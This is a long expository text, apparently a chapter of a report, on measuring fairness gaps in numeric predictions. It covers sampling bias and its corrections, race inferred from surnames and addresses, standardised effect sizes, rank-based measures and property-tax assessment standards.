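The 2024 study by Almajed and colleagues mixes these two problems by describing the four independence methods as approximations of a single metric. The KS distance, maximal correlation and the density ratio all indicate perfect fairness in the same situation, but they are different quantities and can rank unfair models differently even when each is calculated correctly.

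The researchers advise using several measures. This would show where they disagree, but as with tolerances, an auditor should choose the measures, the classifier and its settings before seeing any scores.

### How chance inflates a gap

Even a correctly calculated distance tends to be too large in a small sample. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences between identical groups can only push it above zero.

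The eight patients from earlier had a KS distance of 0.5. Splitting their predictions at random into two groups of four would give a slightly larger distance on average, about 0.51 over all 70 possible splits.

Larger samples reduce the bias slowly. Suppose two groups have exactly the same distribution of predictions, with the hospital model's standard deviation of about $1,549. The true distances are zero, but an auditor would on average find:

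| People per group | KS distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | about $270 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | about $88 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about $28 |

The difference in means avoids this bias only if the auditor keeps its sign, so that chance gaps in favour of each group cancel out over repeated samples. For all these measures, the bias is usually much smaller when the true gap is large, since chance is then about as likely to narrow the gap as to widen it.

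Comparing many groups makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital has 4,000 patients and its average error is truly the same in every group. The standard deviation of the errors is $1,265. The auditor subtracts the lowest group's average error from the highest group's:

| Number of equal groups | Patients in each | Average gap due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | $32 |
| 10 | 400 | $195 |
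| 40 | 100 | $547 |

An auditor who switched from comparing men and women to comparing 40 combinations of sex, race and age would seem to find a serious disparity even in a model that has none.

### Correcting the bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising gaps among many groups, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest results. They proved that some are biased upwards and found the same for all six in simulations. They warn that a developer who trusts an inflated figure may sacrifice accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

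They recommend the variance between groups because its bias has a simple formula. On average,

variance of the observed group results = true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

The correction, which dates from 1954, subtracts the last term and treats a negative result as zero. With 40 groups of 100 patients, each group's average error has a squared standard error of 1,600,000/100, or 16,000. If the observed averages had a variance of 25,000, the corrected variance would be 25,000 − 16,000, or 9,000. The typical deviation between groups, which is the square root of the variance, would fall from $158 to $95.

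Auditors often calculate confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed people, with replacement, and redoing the calculation on each sample. These intervals need a second correction because each new sample keeps the chance gaps in the original data and adds new ones, so the amount to subtract nearly doubles. For an average error, this amount is 2σ²/n − σ²/n², where σ² is the variance of the errors and n is the size of the group. In the example, it rises from 16,000 to 31,840.

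In simulations with 5,000 people in 100 groups, Lum and colleagues counted how often 95% intervals contained the true variance:

| Groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

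They also tried the method on the Adult income data, comparing the share of high earners that a model correctly identified in each racial group and each age group. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested a real disparity, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

These examples all have yes-or-no outcomes, but the first correction needs only each group's result and standard error, so it also works for average errors in dollars. Its main limitation is that it corrects a variance, which doesn't show which group is worst off. It also doesn't work for the gap between the best and worst groups. For that gap, or for a KS distance, an auditor can shuffle the group labels many times and report the average shuffled result next to the real one. Subtracting the shuffled average from the real result would overcorrect when the true gap is large.

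*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called *significant excess*, which counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The paper applies it to yes-or-no predictions, but the definition also works for gaps measured in dollars.

Suppose one group's average error is $300 lower than that of the hospital's other patients. If the group has 100 of the 4,000 patients, the 95% interval is about $49 to $551, so the excess is $49. If it has 1,000 patients, the excess for the same $300 gap is about $209. The score helps avoid false alarms, but it mixes the size of the harm with the amount of data, as a p-value does. A developer who used it to prioritize gaps would tend to put small groups last.

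### Confidence intervals for small groups

An interval shows the uncertainty without shrinking the estimate. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) suggests also calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size, and calls the range below it a "no-power zone". If the hospital compared 25 patients with a very large group, any observed gap in average error under about $500 would fall in this zone.

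The usual formula for a confidence interval can fail for small groups. In the example accompanying New York City's hiring rule, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. The formula gives a 95% interval of 33% to 117% for their scoring rate, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If all four had scored above the median, the interval would have had zero width.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, part of Ferrara's thesis, therefore uses the standard method for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a starting assumption. If that assumption is that every scoring rate is equally plausible, three passes out of four give an interval of about 28% to 95%, whereas the city's rule treats the rate as exactly 75%.

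An auditor who uses a distance between whole distributions also needs to know how that distance varies from sample to sample. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (2018) addresses this for Wasserstein-type distances.

Sampling error also affects developers who use a measured gap to train a model. *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn a fairness penalty from the same stream of data as the predictions. Treating the estimated penalty as exact can make the confidence intervals for the model's coefficients wrong.

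### Groups inferred from names and addresses

Many organisations don't record race. US lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages, so auditors estimate it, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames and places:

P(group | name, place) is proportional to P(group | name) × P(place | group).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and a certain neighbourhood is home to one in 20,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 5,000 of its White residents. Someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has a 27% probability of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

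The simplest way to use these probabilities is to put everyone in their likeliest group, but this mixes the groups together. If 10% of the patients labelled as group A really belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B really belong to A, the hospital model's $1,000 gap in average predictions shrinks to $700:

(0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $9,000) − (0.8 × $9,000 + 0.2 × $10,000) = $700.

The Wasserstein distance also falls by 30%, as does the KS distance, from 0.25 to 0.18. This assumes that mislabelled patients have the same predictions as the rest of their true group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove the same result in *ℓBISG* for yes-or-no outcomes within a single area. In Florida's voter file, they found that labelling each voter with their most likely race overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

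Auditors can also use the probabilities as weights, so that the person above counts as 27% of a Black customer and 73% of a White one. This still understates a gap if race affects the outcome among people with the same name and address. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) measured the error using North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular existing method estimated 24.1.

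Their own correction gave 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That is plausible for party registration, but it would fail for a lender or language model that discriminates by name.

Using inferred race can make a gap look larger as well as smaller. Suppose insurance costs more in mainly Black neighbourhoods, whatever the customer's race, and BISG labels many Black customers in mainly White neighbourhoods as White. The customers still labelled Black are then mostly those in expensive areas, so the measured gap can be too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) gives conditions under which the gap is overestimated or underestimated.

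Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found errors in both directions when they linked North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their postal areas. This matters for regulation because insurance rules in New York and draft rules in Colorado allow for testing with inferred race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis of small-business loans with BISG found a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, while one that estimated race from images found a gap of 2.3 points.

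Better methods of inferring group membership help. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that, among voters whose surnames are missing from the census tables, the accuracy of standard BISG varied with neighbourhood income, and newer models of names reduced the errors at every income level. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, reports that language models given a full name and location identified US voters' race with up to 83.8% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first names. Chasalow and colleagues replace the census name tables with lists of typical names, which language models can generate, and have tested this method on religious groups in Lebanon.

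The size of the group determines whether an auditor should worry more about sampling error or wrong labels. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (*De-Biasing the Bias*, 2024) simulated a yes-or-no health tool and found that sampling error was usually the larger problem, especially for small groups. But more data reduce only the sampling error. In the mislabelled hospital example, the gap is $300 too small at any sample size, while its standard error falls from about $219 with 100 patients per group to $22 with 10,000.

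Small groups can suffer from both sampling error and labelling error. Wastvedt and colleagues cite accuracy figures for BISG, which estimates race and ethnicity from surname and address. Given a member of a group and a non-member, BISG assigns the member a higher probability of belonging 93% to 95% of the time for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people. For American Indian and Alaska Native people it does so only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Wastvedt and colleagues recommend recalculating the gap under a range of assumed labelling errors and publishing the full range of results.

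## Making measures comparable across units, models and datasets

An auditor can't directly compare a gap of $1,000 in patients' predicted costs with a gap of £150 in insurance premiums or 0.3 grade points. To compare them, the auditor has to remove the units, usually by dividing each gap by the range, standard deviation or average of the predictions, or by replacing the predictions with ranks.

### Four ways to remove the units

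The table shows each method's results for a sample of 1,000 patients per group from the hospital model, first with the original predictions and then after changing them in several ways. The rank measure, explained below, averages the gap in pass rates over many cut-offs.

| Change to the predictions | Gap in averages | Gap ÷ range | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Gap ÷ average | Rank measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
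| None | $1,000 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Multiply all by ten | $10,000 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Add $10,000 to all | $1,000 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Halve the spread in both groups | $1,000 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Change one in group A to $104,000 | about $1,090 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Multiplying every prediction by ten changes none of the four results, so all of them can be compared across currencies. Other changes affect some of the results but not others.

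Dividing by the range works well for scales with fixed ends, such as exams marked out of 20 and out of 100. Costs have no fixed upper end, so the range depends on the most extreme predictions. One stray prediction of $104,000 cuts the result from 0.09 to 0.01.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the predictions shows how large it is relative to the ordinary variation between patients. But if the predictions vary half as much, the result doubles, even though predictions for patients in group B are still $1,000 lower on average.

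Dividing a measure by the average gives a percentage, which most readers understand. This works only if the scale has a meaningful zero, as dollars do but many scores don't. Under New York City's draft hiring rule, for example, a vendor could improve its ratio by adding points to everyone's score.

Ranks stay the same under any change that leaves people in the same order. They are the safest choice when the data have outliers or odd scales, but they don't show how many dollars separate two people.

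The choice of measure can also determine whether a gap seems to vary between datasets. Suppose young men pay $1,000 for insurance and young women $1,100, while older men pay $2,000 and older women $2,200. In dollars, the gap is twice as large for the older group, but as a percentage it is 10% for both. Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that such differences can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Smithson and Shou (2016) write in *Moderator effects differ on alternative effect-size measures* that two popular effect sizes can even move in opposite directions from one sample to another, and that the conditions for this are common.

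### Cohen's d

The best-known standardised gap is *Cohen's d*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

d = (average in group A − average in group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups.

The 0.65 in the table is d for the hospital model. *Standardized Effect Sizes for Moderated Conditional Fixed Effects with Continuous Moderator Variables* repeats the conventional guidelines, by which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

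These labels have little to do with harm. If salaries have a standard deviation of $30,000, a "small" gap is $6,000 a year. If premiums have a standard deviation of $100, a "large" gap is only $80.

Conventional labels such as "small" can also be a poor match for the effects researchers usually find. In *Effect Size and Power in Assessing Moderating Effects of Categorical Variables*, Aguinis, Beaty and colleagues reviewed 30 years of research on whether the relationship between two quantities differs between groups. They used f², the extra variance explained by letting the relationship differ between groups, divided by the variance still unexplained. The median was 0.002, a tenth of the conventional value for a small effect, and they questioned whether the conventional definitions were suitable.

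### Effect sizes for biased prediction

Personnel psychologists had mostly used significance tests to answer Cleary's question, which was whether people with the same test score go on to perform equally well regardless of group. Nye and Sackett (2017), in *New Effect Sizes for Tests of Categorical Moderation and Differential Prediction*, argued that existing methods could lead to misleading conclusions and proposed a family of effect sizes now called *dMod*.

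The auditor fits a separate line for predicting performance in each group. For each person in group B, the auditor then subtracts the prediction of B's line from the prediction of A's line. The average difference, divided by a standard deviation, is

dMod = (1 / SD_A) × ∫ [line_A(x) − line_B(x)] f_B(x) dx.

SD_A is the standard deviation of actual performance in group A, and f_B is the distribution of test scores in group B. A negative result means group A's line underpredicts group B's performance.

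In the earlier example of college grades, B's line was 0.2 grade points above A's at every test score. If grades in group A have a standard deviation of 0.8, dMod is −0.2/0.8, or −0.25. An advantage of dividing by the spread of actual performance, rather than the spread of predictions, is that developers can't change the spread of actual performance by adjusting the model.

Positive and negative differences can cancel out in this average, so the family includes separate figures for underprediction and overprediction. RDocumentation's *compute_dmod_par*, the manual page for a free function that calculates them, includes inputs for three example groups. They give these results:

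| Group's line compared with the reference line | Average test score | dMod | Underprediction | Overprediction | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel but higher | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Flatter | 0 | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Flatter | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The top and bottom groups have the same dMod, but the reference line is too low for everyone in the top group. In the bottom group, it is too low for the 69% who score below zero and too high for the rest. The direction of the error matters because Cleary's definition, as Hutchinson and Mitchell report it, links bias to unfairness particularly when predictions are too low.

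The measure has not ended the argument about test bias. Dahlke (2019), in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems*, derived simpler formulas with standard errors, so that auditors could also report how uncertain dMod is. Dahlke and Sackett (2021), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, then applied updated versions to college admissions. They concluded that bias was small and that the usual pattern was overprediction for under-represented groups. (The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded the research, and Sackett had been its consultant.)

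In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper disputed this using the same College Board data. They compared Black and White students in 247 college cohorts, and Latinx and White students in 264. In every cohort, the best-fitting model had different intercepts and slopes for the two groups. They also objected that Dahlke and Sackett called dMod a "complement" to significance tests but used it as the standard for deciding whether bias existed.

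Both findings can be true. A model-fit comparison can detect a difference between lines, but it doesn't measure whether the difference is large enough to matter to a student. A dMod close to zero doesn't rule out bias in particular colleges or at particular scores.

A related dispute, over whether employment tests underpredict or overpredict Hispanic workers' performance, shows how much a standardised result can depend on whose standard deviation researchers use. One team put the test-score gap between Hispanic and White people at 0.83 standard deviations, and another put it at 0.76 without correcting for *range restriction*. Range restriction arises because employers have already selected the workers in such studies, so their scores probably vary less than applicants' scores do. For example, a ten-point gap would be 0.67 standard deviations if divided by an applicant standard deviation of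 15, but 1.0 if divided by a worker standard deviation of 10.

Cohen's d and dMod also trade off against each other, because d compares predictions (independence) while dMod compares outcomes at the same prediction (sufficiency). In the original hospital model, d is 0.65 and dMod is zero. In the version with equalised predictions, d is zero, but patients in group A cost $1,000 more than patients in group B with the same prediction. Dividing this difference by the $2,000 standard deviation of true costs gives a dMod of 0.5.

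Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, found the same conflict in hiring. Adjusting a model's scores to narrow gaps between racial groups almost always creates bias in Cleary's sense. If the model can't use race directly, training rewards it for inferring race from other information. It may then penalise highly qualified minority candidates whose records resemble those of the majority.

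### Choosing a measure by its properties

Economists have faced a similar problem with income inequality, where they want to compare countries with different currencies and populations. They often start by listing the properties that a good measure should have. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, applied this approach to the question of which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. Each person receives a *benefit* from the algorithm, and the measure should satisfy these axioms:

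- Anonymity: only the benefits matter, not who receives them.
- Population invariance: copying every record leaves the result unchanged.
- The transfer principle: moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the result, as long as they don't change places.
- Zero-normalisation: the result is zero when everyone's benefit is equal.

Axioms are useful for ruling out measures. The Anderson–Darling statistic, for example, fails population invariance because it grows with the number of records. *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures* checked 15 measures of bias in test questions and found that sample size had a negligible effect on all of them. But real differences in ability between the groups strongly affected some measures and barely affected others, so those measures could give different results for the same test when the groups differ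 in ability.

Speicher and colleagues add two further properties. Scale invariance means that multiplying every benefit by the same number changes nothing. Decomposability means that the total splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The well-known Gini index isn't decomposable, so they chose a family called *generalised entropy*. With one common setting, the formula is

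I = (1/2n) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1],

where bᵢ is person i's benefit, μ is the average benefit and n is the number of people. This equals half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their average.

If the benefit in the hospital model is the prediction itself, total inequality is about 0.0147. Inequality between the groups accounts for about 0.0014 of this, or 9%, and inequality within them for the rest. But much of the inequality within groups isn't unfair, because it comes from some patients being more expensive than others.

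For yes-or-no decisions, Speicher and colleagues define a person's benefit as the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. People who are classified correctly have a benefit of 1, people wrongly accepted have 2, and people wrongly rejected have 0. The researchers prove that reducing only the inequality between groups can increase inequality within groups enough to raise the total.

They describe the approach as suitable for regression too, but adding 1 isn't enough for the hospital's errors. Benefits can't be negative, so the hospital would have to add an amount larger than its worst underprediction, and the score depends on the amount it chooses. In the version of the model that ignores group membership, errors average −$200 in group A and $200 in group B. Adding $10,000 to every error gives a between-group score of 0.0002, while adding $5,000 gives 0.0008, four times as high for the same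 predictions.

Dividing by the average can also produce an odd ranking of models. Speicher and colleagues give an example in which group A makes up 70% of the people who should get a negative result, and group B makes up 30%. One model has a false positive rate of 80% for A and 60% for B, and another has 60% for A and 80% for B. The first model's between-group score is 0.06 and the second's is 0.04, so the second counts as less unfair even though it is worse for the smaller group.

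They present this as an advantage over measures that ignore group size. However, the variance between the groups is the same for both models, and the scores differ only because the average benefit is lower when the larger group does badly. A regulator worried about minorities might not want a measure with this property, even though it satisfies all the axioms.

### Averaging over every cut-off

Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, propose the rank measure in the table at the start of this section. They worked for SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, whose scores other companies use to make decisions. A credit bureau may not know those companies' cut-offs, so the measure averages the gap in pass rates between groups over all possible cut-offs.

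There are two versions. One gives equal weight to every point on the scale, and equals the ordinary Wasserstein distance divided by the range. The standardised version weights each cut-off by how many people have scores there. An auditor can calculate it for the eight patients by using each patient's prediction as a cut-off:

| Cut-off | Group A above | Group B above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,100 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
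| $8,800 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| $8,900 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| $9,600 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| $9,900 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| $10,200 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| $10,500 | 25% | 0% | 25 points |
| $11,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The average gap is 25 percentage points, or 0.25.

Ranking the patients gives the same answer. From lowest to highest prediction, group B's patients are in places 1, 2, 5 and 6, and group A's are in places 3, 4, 7 and 8. Pairing them in order, each patient in group A is two places higher, and two places out of eight is 0.25. Becker and colleagues proved that this always works. If F is the distribution function for everyone together and f is the corresponding density, then

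∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| f(t) dt = W(F(Ŷ_A), F(Ŷ_B)).

The left side is the weighted average gap in pass rates. The right side is the Wasserstein distance after replacing each prediction with its rank as a share of the population.

For the full hospital model, the result is about 0.18. If the hospital picked a patient at random and referred everyone with a higher prediction, the share of group A it referred would be, on average, about 18 percentage points higher than the share of group B. When one group has the higher referral rate at every cut-off, as group A does here, adding 0.5 to the result gives the probability that a randomly chosen patient from that group has a higher prediction than one from the other group, which is about 68%.

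For independence with two groups and no ties, the measure can't exceed 0.5, although Becker and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. It reaches 0.5 when everyone in one group is above everyone in the other. A reader who expects a maximum of 1 would underestimate how large 0.18 is. Doubling the result would fix this.

The measure can also hide unfairness at the hospital's threshold for automatic referral, which has little influence on the average because the top 3% of patients supply only 3% of the cut-offs.

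### Which group the gap favours

A group can be ahead at some cut-offs and behind at others. Becker and colleagues therefore split the total into two parts, one favouring each group, much as Miroshnikov and colleagues split the ordinary Wasserstein distance. In the hospital model, the entire total of 0.18 favours group A. In the earlier example of two groups with equal medians and different spreads, the total is about 0.12, and half of it favours each group.

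Becker and colleagues tried the measure on three well-known datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. This let them check separation by comparing pass rates among people with the same outcome. They also measured the gap in calibration.

For COMPAS, the scores were reversed so that a high score was favourable. The average gap in pass rates between Black and White defendants was 0.161 among those who didn't reoffend and 0.154 among those who did, entirely to the disadvantage of Black defendants in both cases. The calibration gap was 0.034 and wasn't statistically significant. These results match the dispute between ProPublica and the tool's maker, but obtaining them didn't require deciding which of the ten levels count as high risk.

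The German Credit data cover 1,000 borrowers. Becker and colleagues trained one model that used the borrower's sex and one that didn't, and tested both on the 30% of borrowers they had held back:

| Gap between men and women | With sex | Share favouring women | Without sex | Share favouring women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, good borrowers | 0.083 | 1% | 0.048 | 93% |
| Pass rates, bad borrowers | 0.092 | 0% | 0.025 | 62% |
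| Calibration | 0.291 | 46% | 0.299 | 58% |

Removing sex seems to have turned a gap against women into a smaller one in their favour, a reversal that the totals alone would not show. But of the six gaps, only the one of 0.083 was significant at the 0.05 level, so the reversal may be due to chance. For the calibration gaps, Becker and colleagues divided about 300 borrowers into 50 bands, an average of six people in each. Chance alone can produce large gaps in bands that small, which may be why the calibration gaps look so large.

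The Adult income data are large enough for every gap to be statistically significant. Here the two versions of the measure disagreed about where the bigger problem was:

| Model | High earners, by ranks | High earners, by range | Low earners, by ranks | Low earners, by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex | 0.107 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.069 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
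| XGBoost (many decision trees) with sex | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.101 |

Almost all of these gaps disadvantage women. For both logistic models, the gap is larger among low earners when measured by ranks and larger among high earners when measured by range. Most people in the data have low scores, so the rank version gives low cut-offs more weight. The calibration comparison also depends on the version used. XGBoost is slightly better than the logistic regression that includes sex when measured by ranks (0.050 against 0.052), but clearly worse when measured by range (0.138 against 0.105).

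Becker and colleagues also compared their measure with an older one based on how well a score separates the two outcomes within each group. By the older measure, the gap in the logistic model with sex was 0.050, and 98% of it favoured women. Yet women had lower pass rates than men with the same outcome at every cut-off. A model can rank women well against each other and still give them lower scores than comparable men.

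### What carries over to numeric outcomes

These separation results depend on having only two outcomes. A hospital predicting costs would need a separate comparison for every possible cost, or for bands of similar costs, with the problems that bands cause. The calibration measure compares the probability of a favourable outcome, which a cost in dollars doesn't have. Only the independence version applies directly to costs, and Becker and colleagues publish no results for it on the three datasets.

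An auditor could apply the same formula to errors by replacing each prediction with its error and averaging the gap over every cut-off. This would give error parity a measure of size as well as a p-value. For the hospital model that ignores group membership, the result would be about 0.09. For the COVID-19 forecasts that Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested, it would be at least 0.03 for the ensemble and 0.09 for Facebook's forecast if the errors were normally distributed. All five forecasts failed the original test, so this measure would help to tell them apart, though it wouldn't show how wrong they were.

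### When the number is the price

Becker and colleagues wanted a measure that rescaling cannot change, because a company could otherwise use rescaling to hide a gap. Suppose a vendor scores candidates from 0 to 100, and every man gets 60 while every woman gets 40. The distance between the groups divided by the 100-point range is 0.20. The vendor could cut this to 0.02 by relabeling 60 as 51 and 40 as 49, yet an employer hiring from the top of the list would still hire the same people. If the measure uses ranks instead of scores and the groups are the same size, the result is 0.50 both before and after the relabeling.

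Analysts also rescale predictions for innocent reasons. For example, a logistic regression model can output either a probability or the logarithm of the odds. Both rank people in the same order, so a lender that approves the top half would approve the same people with either.

If an insurer charged women $60 a month and men $40, then changed the prices to $51 and $49, women would save $9 a month. The same kind of change was a trick for the hiring score, but here it is a real improvement for the customers, and the rank measure does not detect it.

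| Predictions or prices | Rank measure | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | 0.18 | $1,000 |
| Hospital model, every prediction multiplied by ten | 0.18 | $10,000 |
| Every man pays $1,000, every woman pays $1,001 | 0.50 | $1 |
| Every man pays $1,000, every woman pays $2,000 | 0.50 | $1,000 |

Multiplying every prediction by ten is harmless if the hospital only uses the predictions to choose who gets a nurse. If patients had to pay the predicted amount, the average gap would grow by $9,000, but the rank measure wouldn't change. Whether a measure should change when every number is multiplied by ten depends on what the numbers are used for, so no single formula is right for both uses.

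Ranks don't prevent every kind of manipulation either. If the hospital added random amounts with a standard deviation of about $2,700 to its predictions, the rank measure would fall from 0.18 to 0.09. The average gap would still be $1,000, and the predictions would be much less accurate.

Becker and colleagues advise against using a hard limit to declare a model fair or unfair. If an organisation needs a limit, they recommend choosing one that suits the task. They also recommend investigating the causes of any large gap before deciding what to do. Raghavan and Kim (2024) make a similar objection to the four-fifths rule in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They call the rule a crude test that flags some practices needlessly and misses others that deserve scrutiny.

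For prices, a limit on the rank measure would be misleading. With a limit of 0.10, the insurer that charged every woman $1 more would fail, but one that overcharged one woman in 20 by $10,000 and otherwise treated men and women identically would pass, because men's and women's pass rates could never differ by more than five percentage points.

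## Measures with set limits in property tax, medicine and insurance

A few fields already judge numeric predictions against fixed limits. US property assessors have done so for decades, and in 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on how much a medical device's errors may differ between skin tones. Health insurance, life insurance and age estimation have similar measures, but with weaker limits or none.

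### Property tax

In much of the United States, a local assessor predicts what each property would sell for, and the owner's tax depends on the prediction. When a property sells, the sale price serves as the true value. Dividing the assessed value by the sale price gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1.10 means the assessment was 10% too high.

Assessments are *regressive* if cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, and *progressive* if the reverse is true. Suppose half the homes in a town sell for $100,000 and the assessor values them at $110,000, while the other half sell for $400,000 and the assessor values them at $360,000. If the town needs $5,000 from each pair of one cheap and one expensive home, the owner of the cheap one pays about $1,170, instead of the $1,000 they would pay if assessments matched sale prices.

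The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) publishes a voluntary standard for checking this. The edition in force, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies*, dates from 2013 and contains two measures. The older one is the *price-related differential* (PRD):

PRD = average ratio ÷ (total assessed value ÷ total sale price).

In the example town, the average ratio is 1.00 and the ratio of the totals is 470/500, or 0.94, so the PRD is 1.00/0.94, or about 1.06. A PRD above 1 suggests regressive assessments, and the town's is above IAAO's acceptable range of 0.98 to 1.03.

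The *price-related bias* (PRB) is the percentage change in the ratio each time a property's value doubles. An analyst finds it by fitting a straight line:

(ratio − median ratio) ÷ median ratio = a + PRB × log₂(value).

For the town, the PRB is about −0.11, so ratios fall by roughly 11% each time property value doubles. IAAO recommends a PRB between −0.05 and 0.05. It considers the inequity unacceptable if the whole 95% confidence interval lies outside −0.10 to 0.10.

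IAAO explains that the PRD's range isn't centred on 1 because the average ratio has an upward bias. This statistical reason doesn't address how much extra tax is tolerable. The range has also changed over time. Sorensen (2023) recounts in *Price Related Differential* that the Census Bureau developed the measure in 1957, and that IAAO's first standard, in 1980, treated anything from 0.90 to 1.10 as inconclusive.

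### Why so many counties fail

Sorensen, then Nebraska's property tax administrator, was defending her division's decision not to rely on the PRD alone. In 2023, 58 of Nebraska's 93 counties had a PRD above 1.03. Her staff concluded that assessments were regressive in 32 of them, that a few unusual sales explained the result in 21, and that the other five were unclear.

A few sales can noticeably change a county's PRD. Antelope County had 138 residential sales and a PRD of 1.11, but without three of those sales the PRD was about 1.04. The three properties had sold for between $2,000 and $9,000 and had ratios of 234% to 813%. A ratio of 813% raises the average of the 138 ratios by about 0.05 but barely changes the totals, because the property is so cheap.

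Small samples have the same problem. In Nebraska, 77% of property groups with only ten sales had a PRD above 1.03, compared with 10% of groups with more than 500 sales.

Sale price is an imperfect measure of a property's true value. One Nebraska property sold for $9,000 in June 2021 and $5,000 in June 2022, and no single assessment could match both. Assessors can improve the price-related differential (PRD) without making taxes fairer, by discarding too many awkward sales or by reappraising only the properties that sold.

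Sorensen found no state that strictly enforced the PRD. Utah calculates it but doesn't use it to decide whether a county complies with the law, and South Dakota ignores it for samples of fewer than 30 sales. High failure rates are still common. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) reports that 43.2% of the property categories it tested in 2025 failed the PRD standard, while only 9.8% failed the standard for general uniformity. In Colorado, San Matteo Data Analytics' *Summit County 2025 Property Assessment Study Final Report* (2025) gives a PRD of 1.10 for vacant land.

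### A proposed replacement

IAAO has spent several years rewriting the standard. Its second draft, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), makes a new *vertical equity indicator* (VEI) the main measure. An analyst sorts the sales by value, splits them into equal groups and compares the cheapest group with the most expensive:

VEI = 100 × (median ratio of top group − median ratio of bottom group) ÷ overall median ratio.

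The limit is 10% in either direction. In the example town, the VEI is 100 × (0.90 − 1.10) ÷ 1.00, or −20%, so assessments look regressive.

When a county's VEI is outside the limit, the analyst also calculates a 90% confidence interval for each group's median. The county fails only if the gap between the two intervals is more than 10% of the overall median. IAAO puts the burden of proof on the oversight agency because ordering new valuations has serious consequences for taxpayers.

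IAAO's own example of 54 home sales shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.993 | 0.98 to 1.03 | Within the range |
| PRB | 0.187 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.308) | −0.05 to 0.05, or −0.10 to 0.10 for unacceptable inequity | Outside the narrower range, but not clearly outside the wider one |
| VEI | 48.5% | −10% to 10% | Fails as progressive |

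The median ratio was 0.73 in the cheapest quarter of sales and 1.15 in the most expensive, a very large difference that the PRD did not reflect. But the VEI is also hard to fail with a sample of this size, because the confidence intervals were so wide that the county could fail only if its VEI exceeded about 41%.

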